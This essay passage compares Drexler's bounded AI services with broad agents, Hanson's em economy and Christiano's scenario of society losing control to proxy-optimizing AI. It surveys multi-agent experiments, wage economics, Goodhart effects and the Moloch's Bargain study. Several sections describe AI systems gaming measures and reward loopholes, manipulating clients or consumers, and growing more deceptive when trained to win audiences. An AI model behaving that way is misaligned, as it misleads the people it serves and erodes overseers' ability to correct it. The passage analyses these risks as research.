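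Barnett and Drexler are mostly talking about different things. A broad *model* is a trained network that can do many kinds of work. A copy that translates one document and stops is still an AI service by Drexler's definition. A broad deployed *agent* is a running system with the memory, access and authority to act across many areas of life. A large *firm* may own either of these or a collection of narrow tools. Shah and Ngo were right about the breadth of models, and broad models arrived sooner than Shah expected, before specialized services had covered most tasks. Barnett also expected that few firms could afford the best models, which would concentrate the industry even if no single agent were powerful.

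Broad agents are a closer test of Drexler's claim about value, and people were using them by late 2026. Ethan Mollick, who teaches and researches management, describes several in *The Dot and the Swarm*, published in One Useful Thing. Meta's Muse, then the most popular app in Apple's App Store, and OpenAI's dots both connect to a person's email and other accounts and can act without being asked. One of Mollick's agents found a wrong project number in an email he had written about a town permit, and drafted a correction. Muse found an airline credit that was about to expire.

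Nobody would have thought to commission a service for checking permit numbers. The agent was useful because it could look across everything and find the task itself. These products don't rewrite themselves or pursue their own goals, so they are far from the agent Drexler thought nobody needed. But they show that customers want a deployed agent that can itself do many kinds of work, in addition to having a broadly capable model inside it.

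### Splitting work among agents

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether several AI agents do better than one. An agent here is a language model that works in steps, using tools and responding to the results. The experiments compared a single agent with groups organized in four ways. In one, the agents worked separately and the system joined their answers together. In the others, the agents reported to a coordinator, discussed the task among themselves, or did both. The researchers used nine models and six sets of tasks, and gave single agents and groups the same computing budget.

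| Task | Single agent's average success | Relative change with a group |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office work with many tools | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software problems | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

The groups did well in finance because the work divides naturally. One agent can read regulatory news, another company filings, and a third can assess operations, before a coordinator combines their findings. Crafting an object in Minecraft does not divide as naturally. A single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and makes the object. A group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although both were instantly available, and used much of its budget on messages.

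On average, the groups did 0.3% worse than single agents. Kim and colleagues found that groups tended to lose their advantage once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, as there was less left to gain. But in office work, where single agents already succeeded 63% of the time, one kind of group still did slightly better. The software and command-line results are rough, since each configuration attempted only twenty tasks. Because the agents in a group were copies of the same model, the experiment tested dividing up the work but not Drexler's original idea of dividing the knowledge among different specialists.

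When agents divide up work, they have to tell one another what they know, and they can lose information in doing so. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that a summary can't contain more information about a question than the material it summarizes. An agent that reads everything itself therefore has an advantage over one that relies on another agent's summary. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested questions that require combining several facts, using three families of models and five kinds of group. When both sides were allowed the same amount of reasoning, the single agent did as well as the groups or better. This stopped being true when the single agent became bad enough at using the material it was given, which can happen when there is a lot to read.

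Very long tasks, by contrast, favor splitting the work. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a system that completed a million-step task without an error by splitting it into single steps, which no single agent came close to doing. By a rough calculation, an agent that makes a mistake once in 10,000 steps has about a 4 in 10^44 chance of completing a million steps without one. Suppose instead that three copies do every step and the system takes the majority answer. If their mistakes are independent, two copies will be wrong together on only about 3 steps in 100 million, and the chance of a perfect run rises to 97%. But if even one mistake in a hundred is shared by all three copies, the chance falls to about 36%. Copies of one model had the same training, so they probably will share some mistakes.

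The better arrangement can depend on the model, even for the same task. *WybeCoder* (2026) had models write programs and prove them correct. Splitting the proof into smaller goals helped Gemini 3 considerably, but Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did better working straight through. Anthropic's advice at the launch of its "agent teams" in February 2026 fits the general pattern. The company recommended them for independent jobs that involve a lot of reading, such as reviewing a large body of code, according to Computertrends' *Dost bylo chatování, Anthropic a OpenAI chtějí, abyste jejich boty řídili*.

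These experiments may understate what groups can do now, because newer models have been trained to work together. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them messaging tools and encourages them to reach goals together. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and organized themselves into teams without being told to. In September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days.

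Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that running so many agents makes AI much more intelligent. He finds that extra agents solve many problems faster, but that their benefit on harder problems shrinks quickly and may stop altogether. He admits that there is less experimental data than he would like, and that the experience of the last few months could change the estimate.

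The new systems divide work into narrower jobs, as Drexler expected, but people don't necessarily choose the divisions. Mollick had predicted that managing groups of agents would require careful human design, much like building a company. He now thinks he was wrong and that AI can learn to organize work too. This supports Ngo's view that learned organization would work better than the kind people specify. It counts against Drexler's hope that people would decide how to break up broad goals, although people may still be able to inspect an organization that AI has chosen.

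Human design hasn't disappeared, however. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes a system from Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. Powerful models act as planners, dividing a project into smaller and smaller tasks, and cheaper models write the code. Cursor asked the system to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. Every version of the new system passed the whole test suite, while an earlier system got stuck on conflicting edits. Cursor ran this test itself, but the division of labor makes economic sense because the expensive general model does only the part that needs an overall view. The planner is much like the overseer Ngo had worried about, though its job here ended when the database worked.

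## An economy of emulated people and an economy of services

Hanson's most detailed forecast, *The Age of Em* (2016), describes an economy whose workers are copies of people. It supposes that brain emulations, or ems, become cheap within about a century. An em is a computer model of a particular human brain that thinks and works as that person would. Drexler's services perform bounded tasks, whereas ems are whole people who have careers, make friends and eventually retire. Yet the two scenarios have much the same consequences for human wages, and in both, humans' prosperity depends on what they own.

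### How the em economy works

To make an em, engineers would scan a brain, record its cells and their connections, and build a model that responds to signals as the brain does. They would need fast computers, very detailed scans and a good model of each type of brain cell, but they wouldn't need to know how the brain thinks. In Voices in AI's *A Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that early scans would probably destroy the brain, so the first volunteers couldn't reverse their choice.

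Copying an em is much easier than raising and training a person. Suppose the hardware and electricity for one em cost 50 cents an hour, and an em accountant can earn $20 an hour. People will run more copies of the accountant until competition among the copies brings the wage down close to the cost of running them. Hanson estimates that once about 1,000 people have become ems, and engineers have found about 1,000 useful adjustments to em minds, almost all wages will be within a factor of four of the running cost, which in this example means the accountant would earn at most about $2 an hour.

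Thomas Malthus described the same process in 1798, arguing that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. His model has failed badly for industrial societies, but ems could multiply as fast as anyone could build computers. Skilled ems would earn little more than unskilled ones. *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, by the economist Bryan Caplan, quotes a passage in which Hanson reasons that ems would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than we do, because a lawyer is as easy to copy as anyone else.

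The argument assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they don't band together to keep wages up. Governments could restrict copying, but Hanson thinks this would take strong global coordination and extensive surveillance.

According to the book's *Introduction*, low wages need not mean physical misery. Most ems would live in comfortable virtual worlds without hunger or illness, but would work hard for at least half their waking hours. A typical em would run about 1,000 times faster than a human brain. At any moment, most ems would be "spurs", copies that do a task for a few hours and then end or retire to a much slower speed.

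Hanson expects this economy to double in size about every month, compared with roughly every 15 years today. People can now build machines quickly but not workers, and extra machines are of limited use without someone to run them. Factories in the em economy can produce workers as well as machines. Hanson bases his figure partly on how long factories take to produce their own mass in goods. He also extends a historical pattern in which farming economies grew faster than foraging ones and industrial economies faster still.

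Twelve monthly doublings would make the economy about 4,000 times larger in a year. Caplan (Econlib, 2016) objected that such a claim requires extraordinary evidence, which Hanson didn't have. Hanson's earlier projection from historical trends also gives reason for caution. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, he cited his 1998 estimate that the world economy would shift to doubling every one or two years around 2025. He stressed the large uncertainty, but the date has passed without any such shift.

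The book also assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive, which leaves plenty of work for ems. But language models already do a good deal of office work, and nobody has yet emulated a human brain. This makes an em economy less likely to come next, but Hanson's reasoning about wages and ownership also applies to other machines.

### People and services compared

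Drexler's report cites Hanson's book for an example of computational persons, in a chapter on the potential roles of AGI agents. The chapter doesn't compare the two economies, so the services column below is inferred from Drexler's definition of a service.

| | Em economy | Services economy |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | A whole person who remembers a human life | A bounded task, such as translating a document |
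| Motives | Ambitions, fears and loyalties like those of humans | No motives needed beyond completing the task |
| Who receives the payment | The em, unless someone owns it | The owner of the service |
| Property | Ems can save, borrow and invest | Services own nothing |
| Stopping a copy | May end a person's life | Normally just stops a program |

The two economies would divide income differently. Hanson expects wages to make up a larger fraction of world income, because ems do nearly all the work and most of them earn wages. If services did the same work, their owners would receive the money instead. This difference is partly a matter of accounting, since ems would pay much of their wages to whoever rents them hardware. But ems can save the rest, so Hanson's later point that paid AIs might eventually own most capital is a natural concern about them. It does not apply to a translation service,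 which has no savings of its own.

People could also own ems as slaves. Hanson notes that low wages would remove most of the profit from doing so, because an owner gains only the difference between what an em's work is worth and what the em costs to run. This is a weak protection, because an owner could still profit by making an em work longer hours, or might simply want obedience.

Drexler argues that some possible AI systems would be persons, and that anyone who failed to treat them as persons would risk "inadvertently committing grave harm". Some people have suggested that humans can be safe only by stunting or enslaving them, or by never creating them. Drexler hopes that highly capable security services would make this unnecessary, and that humans and computational persons could live together under effective but minimally restrictive laws.

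He also discusses what Bostrom calls mind crime, meaning harm to minds inside a computation. Drexler thinks people could avoid much of this danger because a system can solve difficult problems without being a mind. That gives developers a reason to prefer services to ems, but they would still need a way to check that a particular service isn't a mind. Drexler says we may need help from advanced AI to understand what could harm persons unlike ourselves.

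Caplan doubts that even ems would be conscious, and asks in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* why mere simulations would be. If he is right, stopping a spur harms nobody, and the em economy is morally much like a services economy. Otherwise, the em economy contains billions or perhaps trillions of people, many of whom exist separately for only a few hours.

### What happens to human wages

If a machine can do an hour of bookkeeping for $2, a business won't pay a person much more than that for the same work, whether the machine is an em earning a wage or a service whose owner charges a fee. An em can live on $2 an hour if its hardware costs 50 cents an hour, but a person working forty hours a week would earn only $80. Hanson expects ordinary humans to lose the ability to earn wages in the em era.

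Full automation would not necessarily drive all wages down in this way, as the economist Philip Trammell explains in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*. If an hour of machine time could produce $50 worth of other goods, nobody would sell it to the bookkeeping firm for $2. The price of machine time would rise, and the limit on the human wage would rise with it.

Total wages equal output multiplied by the labour share, the fraction of output that goes to workers. The labour share is now around 60%, according to *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a conversation with the economists Trammell and Alex Imas. In almost any economic model, full automation would greatly raise output and greatly lower the labour share. If output rose a hundredfold, total wages would rise by two-thirds with a labour share of 1%, but fall by five-sixths with a share of 0.1%.

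Trammell uses simple formulas to show how the result depends on the way machines and people work together. In the table, capital means machines, adjusted for productivity, and there is one unit of human labour.

| Relationship between machines and people | Output | Wage with 100 units of capital | Wage with 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can replace people but also make them somewhat more productive | (√capital + √labour)² | 11 | 101 |
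| Machines are perfect replacements for people | capital + labour | 1 | 1 |
| Machines are perfect replacements, and both compete for limited resources | √(capital + labour) | 0.05 | 0.005 |

With 10,000 units of capital, workers receive 1% of output or less in every row, but wages have risen in one case and collapsed in another. The usual fear about automation corresponds to the bottom row, where more machines share the same land and minerals, so each machine or person produces less.

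Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* identifies another source of crowding. The world's computing capacity doubles every few years, but doubling the American railway network would require planning and slow permits. If AI workers multiply much faster than the physical capital they need, each additional worker adds less to output. Trammell thinks natural resources are only a weak constraint at present, since a small share of output pays for them. He would therefore assume that doubling all labour and capital doubles output, as long as the economy isn't too different from today's. A fully automated economy might be very different, so this assumption may not hold there.

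Wages can also fall without crowding. Investors choose between equipment that helps people work and equipment that works alone. If the second kind improves much faster, they will move their money into it and leave people with only the most necessary tools. In Trammell's example, wages then fall towards zero. If both kinds improve at the same rate, wages rise.

These conditions are hard to predict, and calculations of future wages can depend on arbitrary choices. Trammell criticizes a 2024 calculation by Korinek and Suh in which wages settle at a low level once machines can perfectly replace workers. He found that an equally reasonable way to set up the problem could give an arbitrarily different answer.

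### Why ownership matters more

Hanson's growth paper shows how people could become richer even if their wages fell. His simplest model is

output = technology × labour^0.25 × other capital^0.5 × computers^0.02

Hanson counts machines intelligent enough to do human jobs as labour, and assumes that the price of computers halves every two years. While intelligent machines are too expensive to use, wages rise with output per person. Once they are worth buying, investors build them until a worker brings in no more than an equivalent machine would. From then on, wages fall as fast as computer prices.

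In the model, growth rises from 4.3% to 45% a year because investors can now expand the workforce as quickly as they can build cheaper machines. It treats emulated people who repay the cost of their creation the same as machines that investors own outright.

The exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70%. Hanson chose diminishing returns to keep growth steady and his estimates conservative. But diminishing returns are also the condition under which Trammell finds that perfect replacements reduce wages, so Hanson's estimates are less conservative for wages than for growth.

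A person with some investments could do very well in this economy. Suppose she starts with $50,000 a year from her job and $5,000 from investments, after reinvesting enough to keep a constant share of the world's capital. Her wages halve every two years, while her investment income grows with output, about two and a half times over the same period:

| Years after machines start replacing workers | Wages | Investment income she can spend | Total |
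|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 | $5,000 | $55,000 |
| 2 | $25,000 | $12,300 | $37,300 |
| 4 | $12,500 | $30,200 | $42,700 |
| 6 | $6,250 | $74,400 | $80,650 |

After six years, a neighbour with the same job but no investments would have only $6,250. Even the investor's share of the economy could shrink if she spent too much. If capital returned 50% a year while the economy grew by 45%, she would need to reinvest nine-tenths of her return to keep her share constant.

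Workers might also have little time to prepare. In Hanson's example from a version of the model where automation spreads gradually, machines go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years. Wages can rise for a long time before they fall, so good wages today don't show that a fall is far off.

One possible exception is work that customers specifically want from a human. Imas and Trammell call this the relational sector, and Hanson's paper also allows for it, giving the example of the status of being served by a real person. If the exponent on exclusively human work falls from 0.25 to 0.05 instead of to zero, wages again rise with total output, but output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

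In the book, Hanson expects humans to live mostly on investments in the em economy. They start out owning all the capital, so their total wealth rises fast even as their share of the world's wealth falls. He advises readers to hold assets that don't depend on their wages. Caplan agrees with much of this, writing in Econlib that human and robot wages will both fall to subsistence but that human consumption will be much higher, because people will own land, capital and vast numbers of robots.

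These forecasts concern humans as a group, and a group can be rich while many of its members own nothing. Trammell expects most people to eventually live on redistribution or on investments that might start small. He suggests that full automation could make governments more willing to redistribute income, because high taxes can discourage productive people from working, but robots don't need an incentive to work.

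Owners also need their property rights to last. Hanson compares future humans to today's retirees, whom younger people rarely kill or rob. He thinks the institutions ems use to keep peace among themselves would also protect the weak. This is plausible if robbing humans would make ems' own property less secure, but less convincing if ems can easily treat humans as an exception. A services economy avoids having workers who might want the owners' wealth for themselves, though people could still lose their share to other people, particularly if ordinary citizens lost political influence.

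### Descendants or replacements

Hanson presents his book mainly as a forecast. He says the future he describes may trouble readers, but he doesn't think their discomfort shows that something has gone wrong. He compares the arrival of ems with the shifts from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. Our ancestors would have found many of our habits strange or wrong, as we find many of theirs. In his view, values change less through moral progress than through people adapting to new circumstances, so we should expect our descendants to have values we dislike.

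He grants that parents may disown children who oppose their values strongly enough, but says they should first try hard to see things from the children's point of view. He thinks most ems would be glad to exist. They would mostly be copies of people who love their work, and would remember agreeing to do it.

The historical comparison explains why values are likely to change, but not why the people displaced by that change should accept it. According to Hanson, farming and industrial societies quickly displaced and dominated people who kept to older ways of life, and industry displaced almost all foragers. This was a catastrophe for many of the displaced people, even if their successors were content.

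Caplan also objected to how Hanson reassures readers about low wages. Hanson had pointed out that near-subsistence wages were normal for almost all animals, and for most humans until a few hundred years ago. In his Econlib review, Caplan asked readers to imagine telling this to a middle-class American whose child was going to earn a subsistence wage, and he thought it would make the parent feel worse.

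The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander accepted nearly all of the book's claims about what an em economy would be like, but he thought it could lead to something much worse. *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson's reply, quotes at length Alexander's argument that companies gain efficiency by removing humans, first as workers and then as investors and consumers, until the economy runs without them. Alexander expected employers to give ems stimulants and suppress their sexual desires so that they thought only about work. He wasn't sure what it would mean for such workers to be conscious.

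Hanson answered that competition would preserve more of human nature than Alexander feared. Workers who take breaks get more done, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and love can strengthen useful relationships. He noted that Alexander had a demanding job and still wrote long, careful essays, and said an em economy would want many copies of him, much as he was.

This is a good answer as long as human traits remain the best way to get work done. Hanson thinks they will at first, because brains are too complex for engineers to redesign easily. But a commenter on his reply observed that a company would gladly switch to an em that did the same work with 10% less computing power. Whoever found that improvement could charge a whole industry for it, so many researchers would look for one. Hanson offers no long-term assurances, and he expects the em era to last only a year or two of human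 time before something unknown replaces it.

A services economy would not need workers with human traits, since a translation service can do its job without friendships or rest. People who care most about having successors whose lives are worth living might find it a worse replacement for humanity than an em economy. For those who care most about humans now alive, a services economy could be better, because bounded services have no lives of their own to put first. Caplan similarly argues that humans will stay in charge of politics and business as long as AIs are psychologically like robots.

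Hanson expects many humans to feel little kinship with ems. In *Fuller on Age of Em*, he observes that when people imagine stepping into a *Star Trek* transporter, only half regard the person who steps out as themselves. When they imagine stepping out, almost all identify with the person who stepped in. He concludes that we identify more readily with our ancestors than with our descendants, so humans are less likely to see ems as basically the same as themselves. He thinks this could cause trouble during the early transition, when human opinions would matter more than later.

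## What happens when many bounded services optimize measurable proxies

Bounded services have no ambitions of their own, but their developers need a way to judge which version is better. They usually pick something they can count, such as sales, clicks or customer ratings, as a proxy for what people want. Part I of Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes how a society could lose control of its direction because AI systems become extremely good at raising these numbers.

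### Getting what we can measure

Christiano gives the example of someone who wants a voter, Bob, to vote for Alice. They can try many ways of persuading him and keep whichever works, or build a model of Bob and search for the message most likely to win him over. Both methods work because the result can be measured easily and soon. Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice is much harder, because it may take years to learn whether her election led to the kind of society he wants. The helper therefore can't rely on trial and error and has to understand the question.

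Other goals come in similar pairs. Reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime, and raising people's reported satisfaction is easier to measure than helping them live well. People already find the measurable goal easier to pursue. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap, because it can search through far more strategies than people can. His examples show where this might lead:

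| Institution | What people measure | How AI systems eventually improve the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | Profit | Manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft |
| Investors' advisers | Whether investors think their money is having an effect | Persuading investors that it is |
| Police | Complaints and the public's sense of security | Hiding failures, suppressing complaints, coercing citizens |
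| Legislatures | Whether laws seem to address real problems | Making problems harder to see and telling convincing stories about them |

People notice these failures at first and correct them. A city that catches its police discouraging complaints might start counting hospital admissions for assault instead. But as the whole system grows more complicated, people can no longer work out the needed corrections on their own. They turn to AI for this too, and they train the overseeing systems by trial and error, which again requires something measurable. If citizens judge an auditing service by how reassured they feel, the auditor has much the same incentive as the police. Eventually, any large attempt at reform meets resistance from millions of systems, each pursuing a simple goal.

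Christiano doesn't expect a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. In his scenario, people really do get richer for a while, and intellectuals can reasonably disagree about whether life is improving. Many ordinary people sense a problem but demand poorly aimed reforms. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI research podcast AXRP, Christiano compared humanity to a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, finds that nothing ever happens, and can't discover what is going on or whom to hold responsible.

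### The argument against a world of services

Christiano's essay suggests an argument against CAIS, although he doesn't make it himself:

1. Developers select services by measures that are easy to collect.
2. These measures leave out some of what people care about.
3. Strong selection on such a measure eventually damages what it leaves out.
4. People cannot revise the measures fast enough to prevent the damage.
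5. The damage from many services adds up instead of cancelling out.
6. Therefore people could lose control of where society is going, even if every service is bounded and none seeks power.

Limits on a service determine how long it runs and what resources it uses, but not what its developers reward, so a bounded service can still optimize a poor measure. This argument doesn't depend on Part II of the essay, in which some systems come to seek influence for themselves.

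Suppose readers rate a translation service by how smoothly its translations read. A version that guesses confidently at an ambiguous clause in a contract will get better ratings than one that points out the ambiguity. After several rounds of updates, the service hardly ever points out ambiguities, even though each translation still begins, ends and stays within its budget, as Drexler wants.

Drexler would probably accept that developers select services in this way. He describes each stage of AI development as producing something optimized for a performance measure. He also notes that nobody needs to define translation formally, because the training data and the measures of success define the task implicitly. This makes development much easier, but any mistake in the measure becomes part of the task.

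It is less certain that measures will keep leaving out so much, because AI could make many things cheaper to measure. For what a short telephone survey costs today, a city could have an AI interview thousands of residents at length about crime and compare their answers with hospital and insurance records. Christiano's prediction requires AI's ability to exploit measures to improve faster than its ability to measure. He has a reason to expect this, since a system can try many strategies against a measure that people revise only occasionally, but he offers no evidence about which will improve faster.

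### When a better score does harm

An imperfect measure is often good enough. Suppose a company tries 1,000 versions of a service and keeps the one with the highest score, where

proxy score = true value + error

Suppose value and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the company could see true value, the best of the 1,000 versions would have an expected value of about 3.2. The proxy score has a standard deviation of √2, so the highest score will be about 4.6. On average, half of that score comes from error, so the winner's expected value is only about 2.3.

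The company thinks the version it chose has a value of 4.6, but the actual value is 2.3. That is still better than a version picked at random, which would have an expected value of 0, and the winner improves as the company tries more versions. If errors were always like this, Christiano would have little to worry about.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that the outcome depends heavily on how common extreme errors in the proxy are. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) If errors follow a bell curve, one ten times the usual size practically never happens. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values become rare much more slowly, as with personal wealth, where a few people have thousands of times the average. If the error is heavy-tailed, and value is independent of it and has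 a lighter tail, selecting for ever higher scores eventually gives results no better than average. This is because an extremely high score probably comes from an enormous error, even though a moderately high one probably indicates a good product.

A loophole in the scoring rules can produce such an error. Kwa and colleagues mention an AI that learned to get high scores in a racing video game without completing the course. The last column of the following table shows what happens if one version in 10,000 has a loophole. Loopholes add huge amounts to the score, and these amounts vary so much that true value no longer affects which version wins.

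| Versions tried | Expected value if measured directly | Expected value with ordinary error | Expected value with ordinary error and rare loopholes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

A company that tried 1,000 versions would hardly notice the loopholes in its measure. It might conclude that the measure worked well and then get much worse results from a larger search. This supports Christiano's view that people could rely on a proxy safely for years before more powerful optimization made it useless.

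Kwa and colleagues focused mainly on reward models, which predict how people would rate an AI's answers. Developers use them to train language models, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the original model's behaviour. The paper proves that this penalty may not help if errors are heavy-tailed, because a model can behave normally almost all the time and very rarely produce an output with an enormous score. But when they tested two reward models on tens of thousands of texts, the scores mostly looked light-tailed, and a search for texts with abnormally high scores found only modest ones. This is reassuring about those two models. However, the proof that light-tailed errors are harmless assumes that error and value are independent, which Kwa and colleagues doubt.

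### What the measure leaves out

Even the loopholes in the table only reduce the expected value to that of a random choice. Optimization makes people worse off than when they started only if raising the score uses up something they value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analysed a model in which this happens. People care about several goods that compete for limited resources, but the AI's objective includes only some of them. In one example, a company that recommends content cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four amounts, and because users have limited attention, the squares of those amounts can't add up to more than 100.

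Revenue is easy to measure, quality is harder, and well-being is harder still. Suppose the company tells the system to maximize revenue plus quality. With illustrative starting values, the results are as follows:

| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
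| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system shifts attention from plentiful goods to scarce ones, which helps everyone. But it continues past the best point because its objective doesn't account for diversity and well-being becoming scarce. The proxy rises throughout, so a manager who looks only at the proxy sees steady progress.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy for long enough will push total value below any given level, provided two conditions hold. People can't keep gaining by having ever more of one good and ever less of another, and at least one good omitted from the proxy can fall very low. Reviewers questioned how well the results apply to current real-world settings, according to *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), a summary of the reviews by the machine learning conference NeurIPS. The theorem assumes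 that optimization continues to the end, whereas real companies face laws, complaints and customers who leave.

Drexler could also point out that a bounded service would stop partway through any single job. A service with an hour to improve a web page won't exhaust the community's well-being. But developers keep updating successful products, and each update can push the proxy a little further, even if every job is bounded.

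Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell discuss two remedies. One is to make the AI leave unchanged everything its objective doesn't mention, which is difficult when nobody can list all those things. The other is for people to keep changing the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can guarantee improvement if people always choose the goods that matter most at the moment, and if the system doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't interfere with their ability to change the objective.

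The second remedy closely resembles Christiano's stage of patching proxies, and the conditions help explain why he expects patching to fail. In his story, the world becomes too complicated for people to tell which goods are running short, and the systems they try to correct resist. CAIS has an advantage because developers release fixed versions and can reconsider the measure before each release. How much this helps depends on whether they can detect the damage by then, and a fall in well-being that takes five years to show up won't influence a product that changes every month.

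### Approval models and honest advice

Drexler's main proposal for keeping services in line with human wishes is to have AI learn what people approve of. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out that nearly everything people write concerns what other people do and what someone thinks of it. An AI could therefore learn from news, history, fiction, law and philosophy, and developers could ask the public to come up with hypothetical cases that fool it. The model would predict whether people would approve of a plan, and other services could consult it before acting. If the model predicted that people would care about part of a plan but couldn't predict whether they would approve, the service could ask them.

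Such a model would catch many crude mistakes. It would predict that people don't want their police to suppress complaints, even if a city's targets didn't mention this. But Drexler recognizes that a model of approval may miss harms that nobody foresaw. He thinks the criteria for approval may be fairly simple for a self-driving car but "intractable" for tasks with broad effects on human affairs, as in most of Christiano's examples.

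Predicted approval is also a proxy. If a service searches for the plan with the highest predicted approval, it may find one that only sounds good, or one that exploits an error in the model that predicts approval. Using the model only to veto plans is safer, because raising predicted approval beyond the minimum then gains the service nothing. But a service that keeps revising its plan until the model accepts it will still tend to find plans that the model wrongly accepts.

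Drexler observes that an AI that tries to get results through its advice has a reason to manipulate people into following it. Suppose an honest adviser recommends a plan worth 10 points to each client who follows it, and half of clients do. A competing adviser plays down the risks of a plan worth 8 points, and 90% of clients follow it. The honest adviser produces an average of 5 points per client and the manipulative one 7.2, so a developer who rewards overall results will choose the manipulative one.

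Drexler proposes rewarding the adviser only for how good the results would be *if* the client followed the advice. The honest adviser then wins 10 points to 8, and the adviser gains nothing by making the client more likely to accept. It can offer several options, explain their drawbacks and risks, and leave the choice to the client.

This is a real improvement, and it shows that useful advice doesn't have to be manipulative. It is hard to apply, though, because developers usually see results only for clients who followed the advice. A diet service could improve its average result by wording its advice so that only the most determined clients follow it. Developers also still need a way to measure results. A career advice service judged by the satisfaction clients report after six months could do well by encouraging them to expect less from life.

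Drexler admits that companies may have little reason to adopt his scheme. If developers compete and measure success by demand, they will tend to favour appealing advice even when it is harmful, much as news organizations can gain attention with false stories. He expects AI to make games more addictive and to surround people with comfortable opinions, and sees enormous scope for systems to "please the people they harm". He doesn't think human oversight solves this, since people can get exactly what they think they want and be worse off. He calls the resulting policy questions "potentially intractable", and separately warns of enormous risks if autonomous corporations use broad knowledge to maximize profit without constraints.

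These concessions bring Drexler close to Christiano, but the two still differ over what the danger is. Drexler writes mostly about people using AI to deceive others for profit and power, and he hopes that other AI services, communicating with large audiences, can counter the deception. Christiano thinks the countermeasures would face the same pressure, because people would also have to judge them by something measurable.

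### Models that compete for an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether language models become less honest when developers train them to win over an audience. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. Another AI, playing 20 people with different personalities, commented on the messages and chose between them. The researchers then trained the model to write more like the winning message. In one version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

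After training, the models wrote about 1,024 new products, candidates or stories in each task. GPT-4o checked the messages for problems, and people checked samples of its judgments. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The following table uses the version with comments throughout:

| Model and task | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Problem | Before training | After training |
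|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

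El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behaviour in the social media posts, and both increased in both models. Across all ten combinations of model and problem, only Llama's disinformation on social media decreased. The researchers had explicitly told the models to be truthful, but after training, one pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. A post about a bombing reported 80 deaths when the article said at least 78.

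Real people responded to the sales pitches much as the simulated customers had. They preferred the trained Llama model's pitch to the original model's in 520 of 925 choices (56%).

These models fit Drexler's definition of a service. Each writes one message and stops, and nothing suggests that either wanted power or meant to deceive anyone. The experiment therefore supports the claim that competition for a measurable result can make bounded services less honest. The increases are mostly small in absolute terms, but could still matter at scale. If Qwen wrote a million sales pitches a day, about 3,600 more of them would be misleading.

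The link between winning and dishonesty is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by about 40% although its sales barely increased, while Llama gained social media engagement while producing less disinformation. Some of the harm may come from retraining a model for any goal. Training the same models on randomly chosen messages would help separate that effect from the effect of training them to win. The models were also small and were trained only once on each example, so the results don't show whether dishonesty would keep growing through years of competition.

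### How the effects could add up

Even if many services optimize bad measures, their errors might partly cancel out. A news service that exaggerates crime could offset a police service that plays it down. Companies and political parties already exaggerate when they argue against one another, and people still learn something from the dispute.

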